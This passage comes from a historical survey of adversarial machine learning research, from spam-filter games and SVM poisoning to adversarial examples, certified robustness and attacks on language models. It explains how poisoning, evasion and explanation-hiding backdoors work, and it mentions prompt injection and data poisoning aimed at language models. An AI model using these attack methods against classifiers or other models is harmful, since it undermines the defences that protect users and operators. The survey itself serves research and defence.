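- a proper model of the opponent, and algorithms designed with game theory
- a definition of the security objective for a learner
- benchmarks for how secure an algorithm is
- formal methods with provable guarantees
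- secure learning for social media spam, plagiarism detection, authorship identification, copyright enforcement, computer vision (especially biometrics) and sentiment analysis.

Hardly any of these is as precise as the questions of 2010. For example, nobody could prove or disprove that practitioners trust a detector. But the list covers people and institutions, which the Berkeley lists mostly left out.

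### Why security teams were wary

Part of the distrust comes from false alarms, which can far outnumber real ones when attacks are rare. Suppose a company's network produces a million events a day, 100 of which belong to attacks. A detector that catches 99% of the attacks and raises a false alarm for 1% of the harmless events would produce 99 correct alarms and 9,999 false ones every day, so only about one alarm in a hundred would be real. At five minutes per alarm, checking them all would take more than 100 people working full time. To get down to 100 false alarms a day, the detector could misjudge only one harmless event in 10,000.

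Rieck had discussed other causes in a 2011 talk for SysSec, a European network for systems security research. In his slides, he asked what was wrong with learning-based security systems and named three factors: how effective and efficient they are, whether people can understand and control them, and whether they withstand evasion. He thought each community knew only half the problem and called for research across both. CPS-VO's *Panel*, an undated panel abstract, lists similar complaints from researchers: the models are black boxes, the tests use off-the-shelf malware whose writers made no effort to evade the models, and there is no consistent way to compare defences.

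Some of the distrust was deserved. In *Dos and Don'ts of Machine Learning in Computer Security* (2022), Arp, Quiring and colleagues, including Rieck, examined 30 papers from the previous ten years of leading security conferences and found widespread mistakes in design and evaluation. Their experiments showed that a single mistake can make a detector look far better than it is. For example, if a researcher collects harmless apps from one online shop and malicious ones from another, a classifier can score well by learning to tell the shops apart. Another mistake is to split old and new programs randomly between training and test sets. The detector can then train on malware newer than the programs it is tested on, which is impossible in real use.

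Such mistakes matter more here than in most of machine learning, because a security team that buys a detector based on such a test discovers the error when an intruder gets past it. They also complicate the history of this field, since attacks on a detector that never worked reveal little about secure learning.

Ten years after the seminar, Apruzzese, Laskov and colleagues (2022) still found a large gap between research and practice. In *The Role of Machine Learning in Cybersecurity*, they wrote that deployment was at an early stage and blamed research for not making clear what machine learning was good for in security. That judgement was too pessimistic about spam filtering, where companies had relied on machine learning since before 2007, and it predates the language models that security teams now use to read code, find flaws and sort alarms. Attackers can use the same models, so the seminar's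 talks on using machine learning for attacks were more far-sighted than they may have seemed.

In 2012, participants asked how to persuade distrustful practitioners to use machine learning at all. Practitioners now use it, and the harder question is which decisions they should leave to it. The first item on the list, detecting attacks and analysing malware, is partly answered. Both have improved a great deal, but neither problem can be solved permanently.

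### Explanations and the people who read them

A classifier's decision is easy to explain if the classifier adds up weights. *Drebin* (2014), by Daniel Arp, Rieck and three colleagues, describes a detector for malicious Android apps that works this way. It gives a weight to each of an app's features, such as the permissions it requests and the network addresses in its code, and blocks the app if the sum is too high. Because these weights determine the decision, the program can show the user exactly which features contributed most, for instance that the app can send text messages and starts by itself when the phone is switched on.

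This is close to what the seminar wanted, but Drebin was also the detector that Pierazzi and colleagues evaded by adding code from harmless apps. An operator can understand why a detector passed a malicious app and still have been fooled. Explanations also help attackers, because a list of the features that led a detector to flag an app shows them what to change. Nadeem, Vos and colleagues, in *Explainable Machine Learning for Computer Security Applications* (2022), sorted the research by who uses the explanations and found three groups: people who use a model, people who design it and people who attack it.

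Neural networks have no such simple weights. Most explanation methods estimate which parts of an input mattered, for instance by measuring how the output changes when each part is changed slightly. The estimate can be wrong, and an attacker can make it wrong on purpose. In *Disguising Attacks with Explanation-Aware Backdoors* (2023), Maximilian Noppel, Lukas Peter and Christian Wressnegger trained networks to change both their answer and the explanation for it when the input contains a trigger, so that the explanation can draw attention away from the trigger. Wressnegger was still lecturing on the limits of explanations in security in November 2025, according to the seminar list of PRALab, the Cagliari laboratory where four of the 2012 participants worked.

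An operator may need information that the detector does not have. Bushra Alahmadi, Louise Axon and Ivan Martinovic surveyed and interviewed people who monitor company networks for *99% False Positives* (2022). Many of the alarms that these people dismissed were correct in that the suspicious behaviour had taken place, but it had a legitimate reason, such as an administrator testing a server. Explaining the detector's reasoning does not help much with an alarm like this, because the operator has to know about the test or find someone who does.

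The seminar's participants wanted operators to guide the learner, interpret its results and prevent unintended consequences. Workable methods exist for guidance, such as the one from AISec 2009 that refers doubtful requests to an expert for labelling. Prevention is harder, because an operator can stop a bad decision only if there is time to look at it, and at a million events a day there is time for very few. An attacker can exploit this by setting off many harmless alarms and striking while the operator works through them.

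Both problems are partly solved. Researchers can explain simple classifiers exactly and produce useful estimates for complicated ones, but no method gives explanations that people can rely on when an attacker could have tampered with the model.

### The opponent as a player in a game

The seminar's participants discussed how to include the opponent in the learning problem, so that an algorithm designed with game theory could come with a guarantee.

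Suppose a mail filter has time to inspect only one attachment in each message closely. Every message has a PDF and a spreadsheet, and an attacker can hide a malicious program in either. A close inspection always finds it. If it gets through, it does 6 units of damage from a PDF and 3 from a spreadsheet:

| | Attacker uses the PDF | Attacker uses the spreadsheet |
|---|---|---|
| Filter inspects the PDF | 0 | 3 |
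| Filter inspects the spreadsheet | 6 | 0 |

A filter that always inspects the PDF, which looks like the greater danger, loses 3 units each time, because the attacker soon switches to spreadsheets. Suppose instead that it inspects the PDF with probability p. The expected damage is 6(1 − p) if the attacker uses the PDF and 3p if the attacker uses the spreadsheet. The two are equal when

6(1 − p) = 3p, so p = 2/3

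and both are then 2 units. The filter has cut its expected loss from 3 to 2 without any extra work, and the attacker cannot raise it by learning the exact value of p. The attacker, for the same reason, does best to use the PDF only one time in three, although it is the more damaging route. Together, the two strategies form an equilibrium.

The guarantee depends on the figures in the table. If a malicious spreadsheet actually does 9 units of damage, the attacker will always use one, and the filter's expected loss is 9 × 2/3 = 6. A filter designed using the true figure would inspect the PDF 40% of the time and reduce the expected loss to 3.6. Getting the attacker's options wrong is worse, because the calculation does not cover an attacker who puts the program in the text of the message.

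In a learning problem, the learner chooses thousands of filter weights instead of one probability, and the spammer chooses how to change every message. It isn't obvious that such a game has an equilibrium, and Dalvi and colleagues had left the question open in 2004. In *Static Prediction Games for Adversarial Learning Problems* (2012), seminar participants Brückner and Scheffer, with Christian Kanzow, gave conditions under which the game has exactly one equilibrium, and algorithms that find it. Roughly, the conditions require strong enough penalties on large filter weights and on large changes to a message. Uniqueness matters because a filter trained for one equilibrium may do badly if the spammer plays another.

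Adversarial training is also a game. The designer looks for parameters θ that solve

min over θ of the average of [ max over δ of loss(θ, x + δ, y) ]

where x is a training example, y its correct class and δ any change that the rules allow the attacker. The attacker moves second and picks the worst change for these parameters. In this game, whatever the defender loses, the attacker gains, which is a cautious assumption. A real spammer gains nothing from a lost invoice. But nobody can usually compute the exact maximum for a large network, so designers use the best attack they can find in a reasonable time, and this turns the guarantee into a hope that no attack is much better.

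Joseph and colleagues, in the summary of their 2019 textbook chapter, describe deriving a separate game between attacker and defender for each kind of attack in the Berkeley classification. Researchers in the field now usually state problems this way. In that sense, they have met the seminar's request for a model of the opponent. They have only partly fulfilled its hope for guarantees, because the guarantees hold only for simple classifiers and for opponents whose goals match the model's assumptions.

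### What it means for a learner to be secure

Barreno and colleagues had asked in 2010 how to determine whether a learning system is secure. The seminar concluded that the field still needed to state the objective properly.

Cryptographers have exact definitions of security. Under one of them, an encryption scheme is secure if an attacker who chooses two messages of equal length and receives one of them encrypted can't tell which it is noticeably better than by guessing. This definition doesn't depend on any particular attack, and it can be used in a proof. The closest equivalent for a classifier is that no allowed change to an input may alter the output, which is just as exact once "allowed" is defined. For pictures, researchers usually allow any change below a certain size. This is convenient, but the size of a change is an unreliable guide to whether it alters what the picture shows. A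 cat is still recognizable after a large change in brightness, while changing a few pixels can turn a 3 into an 8 in a small, blurred picture.

For spam, the definition should allow every change that leaves the message useful to the spammer, and only the spammer knows which those are. Papernot (2018), in *A Marauder's Map of Security and Privacy in Machine Learning*, a keynote at AISec, returned to the principles that Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder set out in the 1970s for secure computer systems. One of these is to refuse access unless there is a reason to grant it. A spam filter that followed this rule whenever it was unsure would lose much of its owner's mail, so the objective also has to penalize false positives. Papernot called the community's understanding of these weaknesses limited but expanding.

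The problem is partly solved. Differential privacy is a security objective in the full sense. Robustness within a fixed distance is a security objective for evasion, although it captures only part of what people mean by a secure classifier. Most of the applications in the manifesto, including malware and spam, have no agreed objective.

### Benchmarks that attackers do not have to respect

A benchmark is a fixed test that lets researchers compare methods. Most of machine learning depends on benchmarks, but a security benchmark, unlike those in other subjects, has to include an attack, and real attackers will not keep using the same one. If the attack is fixed, designers can tune a defence until it withstands that attack and little else. Designing a new attack for each defence gives more realistic results, but they are hard to compare because they depend on how good the attackers were and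 how long they tried.

Researchers proposed a long series of defences for neural networks, tested each against known attacks and reported good results. Others then studied how a particular defence worked, adapted their attacks to it and broke it. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019) wrote in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* that this had happened to many of the defences in the literature. They noted that when a defence survives a test, this shows at most that a specific attack failed.

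*RobustBench* (2021), by Francesco Croce, Maksym Andriushchenko and colleagues, tried to make comparisons fair. It ranks image classifiers under a standard collection of strong attacks and accepts results from stronger attacks adapted to a particular classifier. It also restricts which defences may enter. For example, it excludes classifiers that answer at random, because the standard attacks are unreliable against them and would make them look too strong. The ranking is probably the best answer so far to the seminar's request, but it is a partial one because it measures only robustness to small changes in pictures. The seminar's participants mostly worked on mail, malware and network traffic, where no ranking has comparable authority. In September 2025, Maura Pintor of Cagliari was still speaking at a workshop on machine learning for cybersecurity about how to evaluate models reliably for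 real use.

### How random noise can produce a proof

The 2012 manifesto reported little research on learning methods with provable guarantees of robustness. Work on guarantees against poisoning had begun with a ball-shaped model analysed at Berkeley in 2006. For evasion, randomised smoothing is the method that works for the largest networks, and Cohen and colleagues gave it its standard form.

The method builds a new classifier from any existing one. To classify a picture, the new classifier makes many copies of it, adds random noise to every pixel of each copy, runs the original classifier on each one and returns the most common label. For example, the noise might have a standard deviation of σ = 0.5, on a scale where black is 0 and white is 1, and the original classifier might label 90% of the noisy copies "cat" and 10% "dog".

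The noisy copies form a cloud around the picture. An attacker who changes the picture shifts the whole cloud, and succeeds if more than half of it ends up where the original classifier answers "dog". How far the cloud must move depends on where that classifier draws its boundary, which nobody knows exactly. But Cohen and colleagues proved that the worst boundary for the defender is a flat one at right angles to the attacker's direction, with all the dogs on the far side. In a normal distribution, 10% of the values lie more than 1.28 standard deviations above the average. The noise has a standard deviation of 0.5, so this boundary is 1.28 × 0.5 = 0.64 from the picture. Until the attacker has moved the picture by 0.64, most of the cloud is still on the near side and the answer is still "cat". Any other boundary that gives the same 90% would force the attacker to move the picture at least as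 far.

With more than two classes, the certified radius is

R = (σ / 2) · [ Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B) ]

where p_A and p_B are the shares of the most common answer and the runner-up, and Φ⁻¹(p) is the number of standard deviations below which a share p of a normal distribution lies. In the example, this is 0.25 × (1.28 + 1.28) = 0.64 again. If 99% of the copies had come back as cats, the radius would have been 1.16. The formula needs no knowledge of the network's internal structure, and Cohen and colleagues proved that nobody can get a larger radius from these two shares alone.

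Distance here is the square root of the sum of the squared changes. A radius of 1 lets an attacker turn one black pixel white, or change 1,000 pixels by 8 steps each on the usual scale of 0 to 255. If the attacker spreads the change evenly over a 224-by-224-pixel colour picture, each colour value can shift by only about two-thirds of a step.

Cohen and colleagues obtained these results on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. A picture counts as certified if the classifier labels it correctly and provably would still do so after any change within the radius.

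| Radius | Certified accuracy | Ordinary accuracy of the same classifier |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 49% | 67% |
| 1.0 | 37% | 57% |
| 2.0 | 19% | 57% |
| 3.0 | 12% | 44% |

Larger radii need more noise, and noise hides what is in the picture, so ordinary accuracy falls. The original classifier also has to be trained on noisy pictures. *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) compares results with and without this training on CIFAR-10, measuring distance as the sum of all changes. At a radius of 0.5, one kind of smoothing certified 69.8% of the pictures with the training and 10.2% without it, which is about the rate expected from guessing among ten classes.

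Later work raised the figures. In *(Certified!!) Adversarial Robustness for Free!* (2023), Nicholas Carlini, Florian Tramèr and colleagues used a program that generates pictures to remove most of the noise from each copy, then applied an ordinary classifier. This certified 71% of ImageNet pictures at a radius of 0.5, up from 49% in 2019. *Dual Randomized Smoothing* (2025) lets the amount of noise depend on the picture, because no single amount works equally well for pictures near the boundary and pictures far from it.

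The main drawback is the amount of computation. Nobody can compute the share of cats exactly, so the program estimates it from a sample and uses a cautious lower limit. Even if all the copies in a small sample agree, others might not. With σ = 0.5 and 99.9% confidence, 100 unanimous copies certify a radius of 0.75, 10,000 certify 1.6 and 100,000 certify 1.9. A filter that had to run a large network 100,000 times for every message would be impractical. *Randomized Smoothing Meets Vision-Language Models* (2025) gives tens or hundreds of thousands of copies as typical, and adds that the technique was designed for classification, so it does not apply directly to models that write text. The 2026 method speeds up certification by nearly ten times by approximating the effect of the noise, but it still requires a lot of computation.

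Another approach needs no sampling. Suppose a network's score for "cat" minus its score for "dog" is 0.8, and we can prove that this difference never changes by more than K times the distance the picture moves. The answer is safe within a radius of 0.8/K. One can find K by multiplying the largest stretching factors of the network's layers. But if each of ten layers may double distances, K is 1,024 and the radius shrinks to 0.0008, even if the network as a whole never stretches anything that much. Designers therefore build such networks from orthogonal matrices, which rotate and reflect but do not stretch, so that K stays at 1.

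Keeping the matrices orthogonal during training used to be slow, and most of these networks had at most 32 million parameters. Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026), in *LipNeXt*, found a faster way to do it and trained networks with one to two billion parameters. Their certified accuracy on ImageNet at a radius of 1 was up to 8% higher than that of earlier networks of this type, and it was still rising as the networks got larger. The guarantee is absolute, whereas smoothing leaves a small probability of error.

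Researchers have also applied smoothing to the seminar's own subject. *Traffic-Aware Randomized Smoothing for LLM-Based Network Intrusion Detection* (2026) applied it to a detector built on a language model and then attacked the smoothed detector. In every test, the detector withstood a larger share of attacks than its certified accuracy, by up to 30 percentage points on one traffic dataset. Part of the difference arises because the measured figure, unlike certified accuracy, excludes traffic that the detector had already misjudged before the attack. The researchers had also developed the attacks against a different model, so an attacker who targeted the smoothed detector might do better, though not against certified traffic as long as the changes stay within the certified radius.

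That last condition is the weak point. *Certified Robustness Does Not (Yet) Imply Model Security* (2025), a position paper, makes the general case. Someone who wants a picture to look unaltered has to keep the changes small, but a spammer doesn't. If every word is a feature that is either 0 or 1, adding 30 innocent words moves a message by √30, or about 5.5. Distances between messages aren't comparable to distances between pictures, but to certify anything at that range, a filter would have to tolerate many words being added and removed at random. A certificate also doesn't guarantee that the answer is right. If an attacker has already pushed an input far into the wrong class, the smoothed classifier will certify the wrong answer.

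The request for provable guarantees has been partly met. The field barely existed in 2012, but researchers can now certify networks with over a billion parameters. These guarantees cover only attackers who make small changes to an input, and they hold for only a minority of inputs once the changes are somewhat larger.

### The applications the manifesto predicted

All six applications in the manifesto have attracted attackers, though some were already under attack when it was written. *Facebook Immune System* (2011), by Tao Stein, Erdong Chen and Karan Mangla, describes how the social network ran 25 billion checks a day for spam, fraud and fake accounts, against opponents who changed tactics whenever a check began to work.

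The prediction about biometrics was more accurate. In *Reliable Evaluation and Benchmarking of Machine Learning Models for Real-World Deployments*, Pintor (2025) cites a 2016 paper by Mahmood Sharif and colleagues as one example of how common attacks on AI have become. Sharif's team printed patterned spectacle frames that made a face recognition program mistake the wearer for someone else. Two criminals in China used a simpler method that required no knowledge of the classifier. According to ATLAS, a catalogue of attacks on AI systems kept by the American research organisation MITRE, they fed a tax office's face recognition system video made from photographs instead of the picture from the phone's camera, and collected $77 million with false invoices.

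In authorship identification, the people who evade the classifier may be the ones who deserve help. Greenstadt (2016), in *Implications of Adversarial Learning for Security and Privacy*, suggested that the weaknesses of learning could also be used to disrupt systems that invade privacy. *Misleading Authorship Attribution of Source Code using Adversarial Learning* (2019), by Erwin Quiring, Alwin Maier and Rieck, describes a program that rewrites computer code step by step without changing what the code does, for instance by replacing one kind of loop with another, and checks the classifier's output along the way. This cut the share of programs that the classifier attributed to the right programmer from over 88% to 1%. The essay writers in the study by Juola and Vescovi, who had relied on instinct, were much less successful at evading identification.

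Sentiment analysis, which judges whether a text is positive or negative, attracted interest because companies trade on its results. The call for papers of a later workshop on machine learning and security lists, as an example of a system at risk, programs that predict share prices from the mood of texts. In April 2013, seven months after the seminar, hackers took over the Associated Press's Twitter account and reported explosions at the White House. American share prices fell sharply and recovered within minutes. Many observers blamed programs that read the news and trade automatically, but people sold shares too, and it is unclear how much the programs contributed.

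Researchers, as well as people who upload films and songs, now try to evade copyright filters. In *Adversarial Attacks on Copyright Detection Systems* (2020), Parsa Saadatpanah, Ali Shafahi and Tom Goldstein altered music so that commercial systems, including YouTube's, no longer recognised it. Plagiarism detection has changed the most. In 2012 a student had to reword a copied passage by hand, and a program that compared texts might still detect the copying. A language model can now write a new essay that matches no earlier text, so teachers ask whether a person wrote it, which they cannot determine by comparing it with other essays.

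## What the meetings had in common and what became of them

Three groups did most of the work behind these meetings. Tygar and Joseph led one at Berkeley, Roli led another at Cagliari, and Laskov's moved from the Fraunhofer institute FIRST to Tübingen. Eight people recur:

| | Group | NIPS workshop 2007, special issue 2010 | AISec 2008–2012 | PSDML 2010 | Dagstuhl 2012 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
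| Pavel Laskov | FIRST, then Tübingen | organiser, editor | author, reviewer | – | organiser |
| Richard Lippmann | MIT Lincoln Laboratory | organiser, editor | – | – | participant |
| Doug Tygar | Berkeley | author | keynote speaker, author, reviewer | author | organiser |
| Anthony Joseph | Berkeley | author | author | author | organiser |
| Blaine Nelson | Berkeley, then Tübingen | author | author, programme chair | author, reviewer | coordinator |
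| Benjamin Rubinstein | Berkeley, then Microsoft | – | author, programme chair | author, reviewer | participant |
| Fabio Roli | Cagliari | – | reviewer | – | organiser |
| Battista Biggio | Cagliari | – | author | – | participant |

Nelson connected the groups. He had worked on the Berkeley lists of open problems, then joined Laskov in Tübingen, and while there wrote papers with Biggio. The researchers were few, so they could take up each other's questions quickly, but they also shared assumptions. Nearly all of them studied programs that sorted mail, files or network traffic into harmless and harmful, using features a designer had chosen. These applications clearly had opponents. The researchers paid little attention to programs that name the objects in photographs, which have no obvious opponent.

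The researchers had different aims. The Berkeley researchers looked for theorems, and a proof could settle most of the ten questions they posed in 2010. The Dagstuhl participants worried more about whether security teams would use learning at all. The groups in Cagliari and Tübingen mainly built attacks and measured the damage, and they wrote their two best-known papers together.

### One bad example in a hundred

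Nelson, Biggio and Laskov wrote a position paper for AISec in 2011, and a year later they published *Poisoning Attacks against Support Vector Machines*. Earlier poisoning attacks had mostly targeted simple learners, such as the Berkeley ball, where it is easy to see which data will do harm. This is harder with a support vector machine, because its boundary depends on a few of the training examples, called support vectors, and one new example can change how much each of them counts.

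The attacker copies an example from one class, gives it the other class's label and adds it to the training data. The attacker then moves this example in small steps, each in the direction that most worsens the SVM's performance on a separate set of data. Retraining the SVM to test every possible direction would take far too long, so the attacker calculates the best one from equations that a trained SVM satisfies. As long as the support vectors stay the same, these equations show how a small move would shift the whole boundary. The attacker retrains the SVM only after taking each step.

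The three researchers tried this on handwritten digits, using SVMs trained on 100 pictures to tell 7 from 1, 9 from 8 or 4 from 0. In the runs they show, adding a single picture raised the error rate from 2–5% to 15–20%. Kearns and Li's limit makes only a much smaller increase unavoidable, so a more robust method might have prevented most of the damage.

Results varied considerably between runs because the training sets were small. The attacker could also choose the label of the added picture, whereas a spammer depends on how recipients label a message. The calculation has not transferred well to large networks. Biggio and Roli called it impractical for such networks in 2018, and the 250-document attack on language models did not need it.

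### Evading a curved boundary

In September 2013, Biggio, Corona and colleagues presented *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time* at the European machine learning conference. Six of the eight researchers had been at Dagstuhl a year earlier.

Two of them, Nedim Šrndić and Laskov, were correcting an earlier conclusion of their own. Earlier that year they had described a detector for malicious PDF files, and their most aggressive attack got only 0.025% of the files past it. They suspected that the detector was robust because its boundary was nonlinear and therefore hard to work out. Many people then believed that nonlinear classifiers were safer. Biggio and Roli later pointed out that the attack was of a kind suited to linear classifiers, so its failure was weak evidence that the detector could withstand better attacks.

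A nonlinear classifier still computes a score g(x), here positive for malicious files and negative for harmless ones. The gradient of the score lists how fast it changes with each feature, which tells an attacker what to change first. The attacker in the 2013 paper starts with a malicious file x⁰ and tries to minimise

g(x), subject to d(x, x⁰) ≤ d_max

where d measures how much the attacker has changed. The attacker in the 2010 problem wanted the cheapest disguise that would pass. This one spends the whole budget on getting as far past the boundary as possible, because a designer could catch a file that only just passes by lowering the threshold a little.

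The group used 500 malicious and 500 harmless PDF files and counted how often each of about 100 keywords occurred in them. Removing parts of a PDF can break it, so the attacker could only add keywords. With a linear SVM, the gradient is the same everywhere, so the attacker keeps adding the keyword that helps most. At a false positive rate of 0.5%, five to ten additions got almost every malicious file past the detector.

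Neural networks at first seemed much more robust, but only because the attack got stuck. Their score was 1/(1 + e^(−s)), where s is a weighted sum of the outputs of the network's inner units. The slope of this curve is 0.25 at s = 0, on the boundary, and less than 0.00005 at s = 10, where the network is almost certain that the file is malicious. The attacker's program starts on this flat stretch, finds that small changes make no difference and stops. The group solved the problem by also rewarding resemblance to harmless files, so that the attacker minimises

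g(x) − (λ/n) Σ k((x − xᵢ)/b)

The xᵢ are n harmless files, k is large when x is close to one of them, b sets what counts as close, and λ sets how much resemblance to the harmless files matters. This gave the attack a direction to follow, and many more files got past the networks.

An attacker who did not know how the detector worked could train a copy of it on 100 files labelled by the detector and plan the attack against the copy, with only slightly less success. In a separate demonstration, the group altered a handwritten 3 until a linear SVM classified it as a 7, although it hardly looked like one.

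### The same weakness in deep networks

Three months later, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, reported that barely visible changes to a picture could fool deep networks, and called the changed pictures adversarial examples. They were trying to understand what networks learn and were not thinking about opponents. According to Biggio and Roli, they looked for the smallest change that would alter a network's answer and expected it to be visible in the object or the background.

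For a picture x and a wrong label l, they looked for a change r that minimises

c · |r| + loss(x + r, l)

The loss is small when the network assigns the wrong label with high confidence, and they tried different values of c to keep the change small. They succeeded with every picture they tried on every network they studied. One network, trained on ImageNet photographs, gave the label "ostrich" to every altered picture they show. The average change was 0.0065 on a scale from 0 to 1, less than two of the 256 brightness steps in an ordinary digital picture.

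Some altered pictures also fooled networks they were not made for. Digits altered to fool a network with two layers of 200 units also fooled a network with two layers of 100 units 20% of the time, while larger random noise never did.

The same tests connect this discovery to the older work on spam filters. An average change of 0.062 was enough to make a simple linear classifier get every digit wrong, compared with 0.058 and 0.065 for the two networks, so depth made little difference. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) argued that deep networks are vulnerable mainly because they behave too much like linear classifiers. Suppose a score is the weighted sum of 1,000 features, with each weight either 0.1 or −0.1. If an attacker moves every feature by 0.05 in the right direction, the score shifts by 5. Random changes of the same size would typically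 shift it by only 0.16. A spammer shifts a score this way with thirty words, but a photograph has hundreds of thousands of values, so each change can be too small to see.

### Did later researchers overlook the earlier work?

In the two years to 2018, researchers posted more than 150 papers on the subject. Biggio and Roli objected that many of them implicitly dated the field from 2014, and cited the early meetings as evidence that it was older. They also listed findings that deep-learning researchers had rediscovered, including the use of a substitute classifier. In 2016, Papernot and colleagues published a defence called distillation, which leaves an attacker without a useful gradient. A year later, Papernot and others broke it by attacking a substitute with a smoother score, much as the 2013 group had attacked a copy of the PDF detector.

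Biggio and Roli had a stake in the matter because some of the neglected work was their own, but the dates support their claim. Training on attacks is an even older idea. In 2004, Dalvi and colleagues built a spam filter that anticipated the spammer's changes. Szegedy and colleagues added altered digits to a network's training data and valued the result mainly because the network made fewer errors on ordinary digits, under 1.2% instead of 1.6%.

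The older papers would have been most useful for testing defences. In the Berkeley group's 2010 game, the attacker moves second. Anyone who took that seriously would not have tested a defence only on existing attacks, as many designers did. Biggio and Roli add that researchers focused too much on the smallest change to a picture that would fool a network. Several defences stopped pictures that barely crossed the decision boundary but failed against pictures that the network misclassified with high confidence.

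The early researchers also considered how much effort an attack takes. In his 2018 AISec keynote, Papernot observed that most recent work no longer did so, probably because anyone can alter a picture instantly and at will. An intruder who has to rebuild a working program for every attempt has more work to do.

But the older work contained no defence that would have protected deep networks. Its remedies for evasion were to spread a linear classifier's weights over more features, or to solve games, which becomes too slow with many features. Its proofs about queries covered linear and convex-inducing classifiers. The networks in the 2013 paper had a single layer of inner units, and nobody in this circle had predicted that invisible changes to images would defeat the best classifiers. Reading the earlier papers would still have saved people from some bad tests.

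The neglect did not last. Goodfellow commented on a draft of Biggio and Roli's timeline, and surveys now commonly begin with spam filters.

### Where researchers meet now

AISec accepted four papers on attacks against learning in its first five years. A list kept at Waseda University has 2,806 papers on adversarial machine learning from the year up to 1 September 2026, about eight a day. It continues Nicholas Carlini's earlier list of 13,697 papers. A program chooses the new entries by adding up the weights of the words in them, so the count for the year is approximate.

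AISec still meets alongside the same security conference, and people from the early meetings ran it for some time. Dimitrakakis, Mitrokotsa and Rubinstein wrote the summary of the 2014 meeting in Scottsdale, Arizona (*Workshop Summary of AiSec'14*). All three had been at Dagstuhl, and Dimitrakakis and Mitrokotsa had helped to organise PSDML in 2010. Maura Pintor of Cagliari wrote the 2025 summary with Matthew Jagielski and Ruoxi Jia, according to the listing site rankdblp.

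AISec's topics have changed with the technology. Alina Oprea spoke there about the risks of generative AI in 2024, and Nicole Nichols about securing AI agents in 2025. At the 2026 workshop, held in The Hague on 15 November, one of the poster sessions had 24 papers, compared with ten in the whole programme of 2012. The organisers gave one prize for using AI in security and another for the security of AI itself. Dario Pasquini, Evgenios Kornaropoulos and Giuseppe Ateniese won the prize for using AI in security by turning prompt injection, a form of attack on language models, into a defence. When a language model is breaking into a computer, they plant instructions in the text that it reads.

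Researchers who study attacks on machine learning no longer depend on AISec. NIPS held another workshop on machine learning and computer security in 2017, where Tianyu Gu, Brendan Dolan-Gavitt and Siddharth Garg presented a backdoor that made a network mistake a stop sign for a speed limit sign. The IEEE, an engineering society, has held a conference on secure and trustworthy machine learning since 2023. David Wagner of Berkeley spoke at DLSP's *8th Deep Learning Security* (2025). Also in 2025, the computational linguists' *Special Interest Group for Security* published 16 papers from its first workshop on language models. RAISE's *1st Workshop on Real-world AI Security and Engineering for Cybersecurity Systems* (2026) was planned for September in Rome, for people who build such systems, similar to the practitioners who were scarce at Dagstuhl in 2012.

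### Dagstuhl again, ten years later

From 10 to 15 July 2022, Biggio, Carlini, Laskov and Konrad Rieck held another seminar at the centre, according to Dagstuhl's *Security of Machine Learning*. Five of the 24 participants had also been there in 2012: Biggio, Laskov, Rieck, Šrndić and Aikaterini Mitrokotsa. Nobody came from Berkeley. The questions had changed less than the people:

| | 2012 | 2022 |
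|---|---|---|
| Opponents | How should designers model the opponent? | Which attacks are likely in practice? |
| Security objective | What does it mean for a learner to be secure? | Can "adversarial robustness" have a formal definition? |
| Guarantees | Which methods come with proofs? | What kinds of guarantee are realistic? |
| People | How can practitioners understand and trust a detector? | Can they trust the explanations? |
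| Applications | Who outside computer security will need secure learning? | Where will attacks appear, other than on images? |

In 2012 researchers had too few models of the attacker, and by 2022 they had so many that they asked which ones were realistic. *Security of Machine Learning*, the report on the 2022 seminar by Biggio, Carlini and colleagues, says the field still had no comprehensive theory. One working group complained that most papers tested attacks on the same old image datasets and neglected areas such as finance, which may be more attractive to attackers. The group blamed incentives. Companies seldom let outsiders test their systems, and when someone publishes a flaw in a real product, the company fixes it and nobody can build on the result.

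Kathrin Grosse reported on interviews with 15 practitioners and a survey of 139. Some had seen poisoning or evasion in practice, but neither seemed common. Rieck warned that some explanation methods produce sensible-looking results even for a network with random weights, so a convincing explanation is not evidence that the network has learned anything.

Another group returned to retraining. A malware detector trained only on new files forgets old ones, and keeping every file is expensive. Methods for learning continuously without forgetting exist, but they are designed for average accuracy, not for an opponent who looks for what the detector has forgotten.

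The group that discussed how much effort an attack takes considered computing time, the number of accounts an attacker needs and several other measures. It agreed that the number of queries would be most useful in most cases, which was close to where Lowd and Meek had started in 2005. The group noticed that the right way to average the number of queries depends on the attacker's aim. The typical number matters for someone who has to get one particular film past a copyright filter, but only the lowest numbers matter for someone who wants to post any forbidden picture and can pick the easiest. The group also suspected that noise, answering only yes or no, and some memory of earlier queries might be enough to make attacks by query almost impossible. A year later, Feng and colleagues almost always got past defences that remember queries.

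The seminar led to new research, as the 2012 seminar probably had. Dagstuhl credits the later one with *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*, by Giovanni Apruzzese and others, and with the study in which Carlini and colleagues showed how to poison copies of Wikipedia.

### Is the field making progress?

*Adversarial ML for LLMs Is Not Making Any Progress*, a position paper by Javier Rando, Jie Zhang, Carlini and Florian Tramèr, argues that the field has moved from problems it could not solve to harder ones that it cannot even measure. The paper first appeared in February 2025, and ICML, another large machine learning conference, published it in 2026.

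Someone attacking an image classifier might be allowed to change each pixel by up to 8 steps out of 255, and succeeds if the label changes. Someone attacking a language model may write anything, and can sometimes retrain the model too. The attack succeeds if the answer is "harmful", which nobody has defined, so researchers often ask another language model to judge the answers. A defence whose filter resembles the judge can score almost perfectly while missing the harmful answers that the judge also misses. People still find better attacks than programs do, so a designer cannot run a strong attack automatically. Companies also change their models without notice, which makes tests hard to repeat.

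Rando and colleagues listed seven such difficulties across six research areas, and only poisoning had all seven. Developers train a language model in several stages, and a later stage can overwrite what an attacker planted in an earlier one. A proper experiment also needs a clean model for comparison, and training a leading model can cost millions of dollars. Privacy has also become harder to define. A model that can recount the plot of *Harry Potter* may have learned it from reviews and Wikipedia, so this ability does not prove the book was in the training data.

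They also respond to objections to their own view. One is that the old problems were toy problems, and that the new ones are harder because they are real. They accept much of this, but answer that researchers who cannot solve the toy problems have little hope of solving the real ones. Another objection is that preventing harmful answers should be easier than classifying pictures, since a model should never explain how to build a bomb, whatever the context. They reply that an attacker can split such a request into harmless-looking questions.

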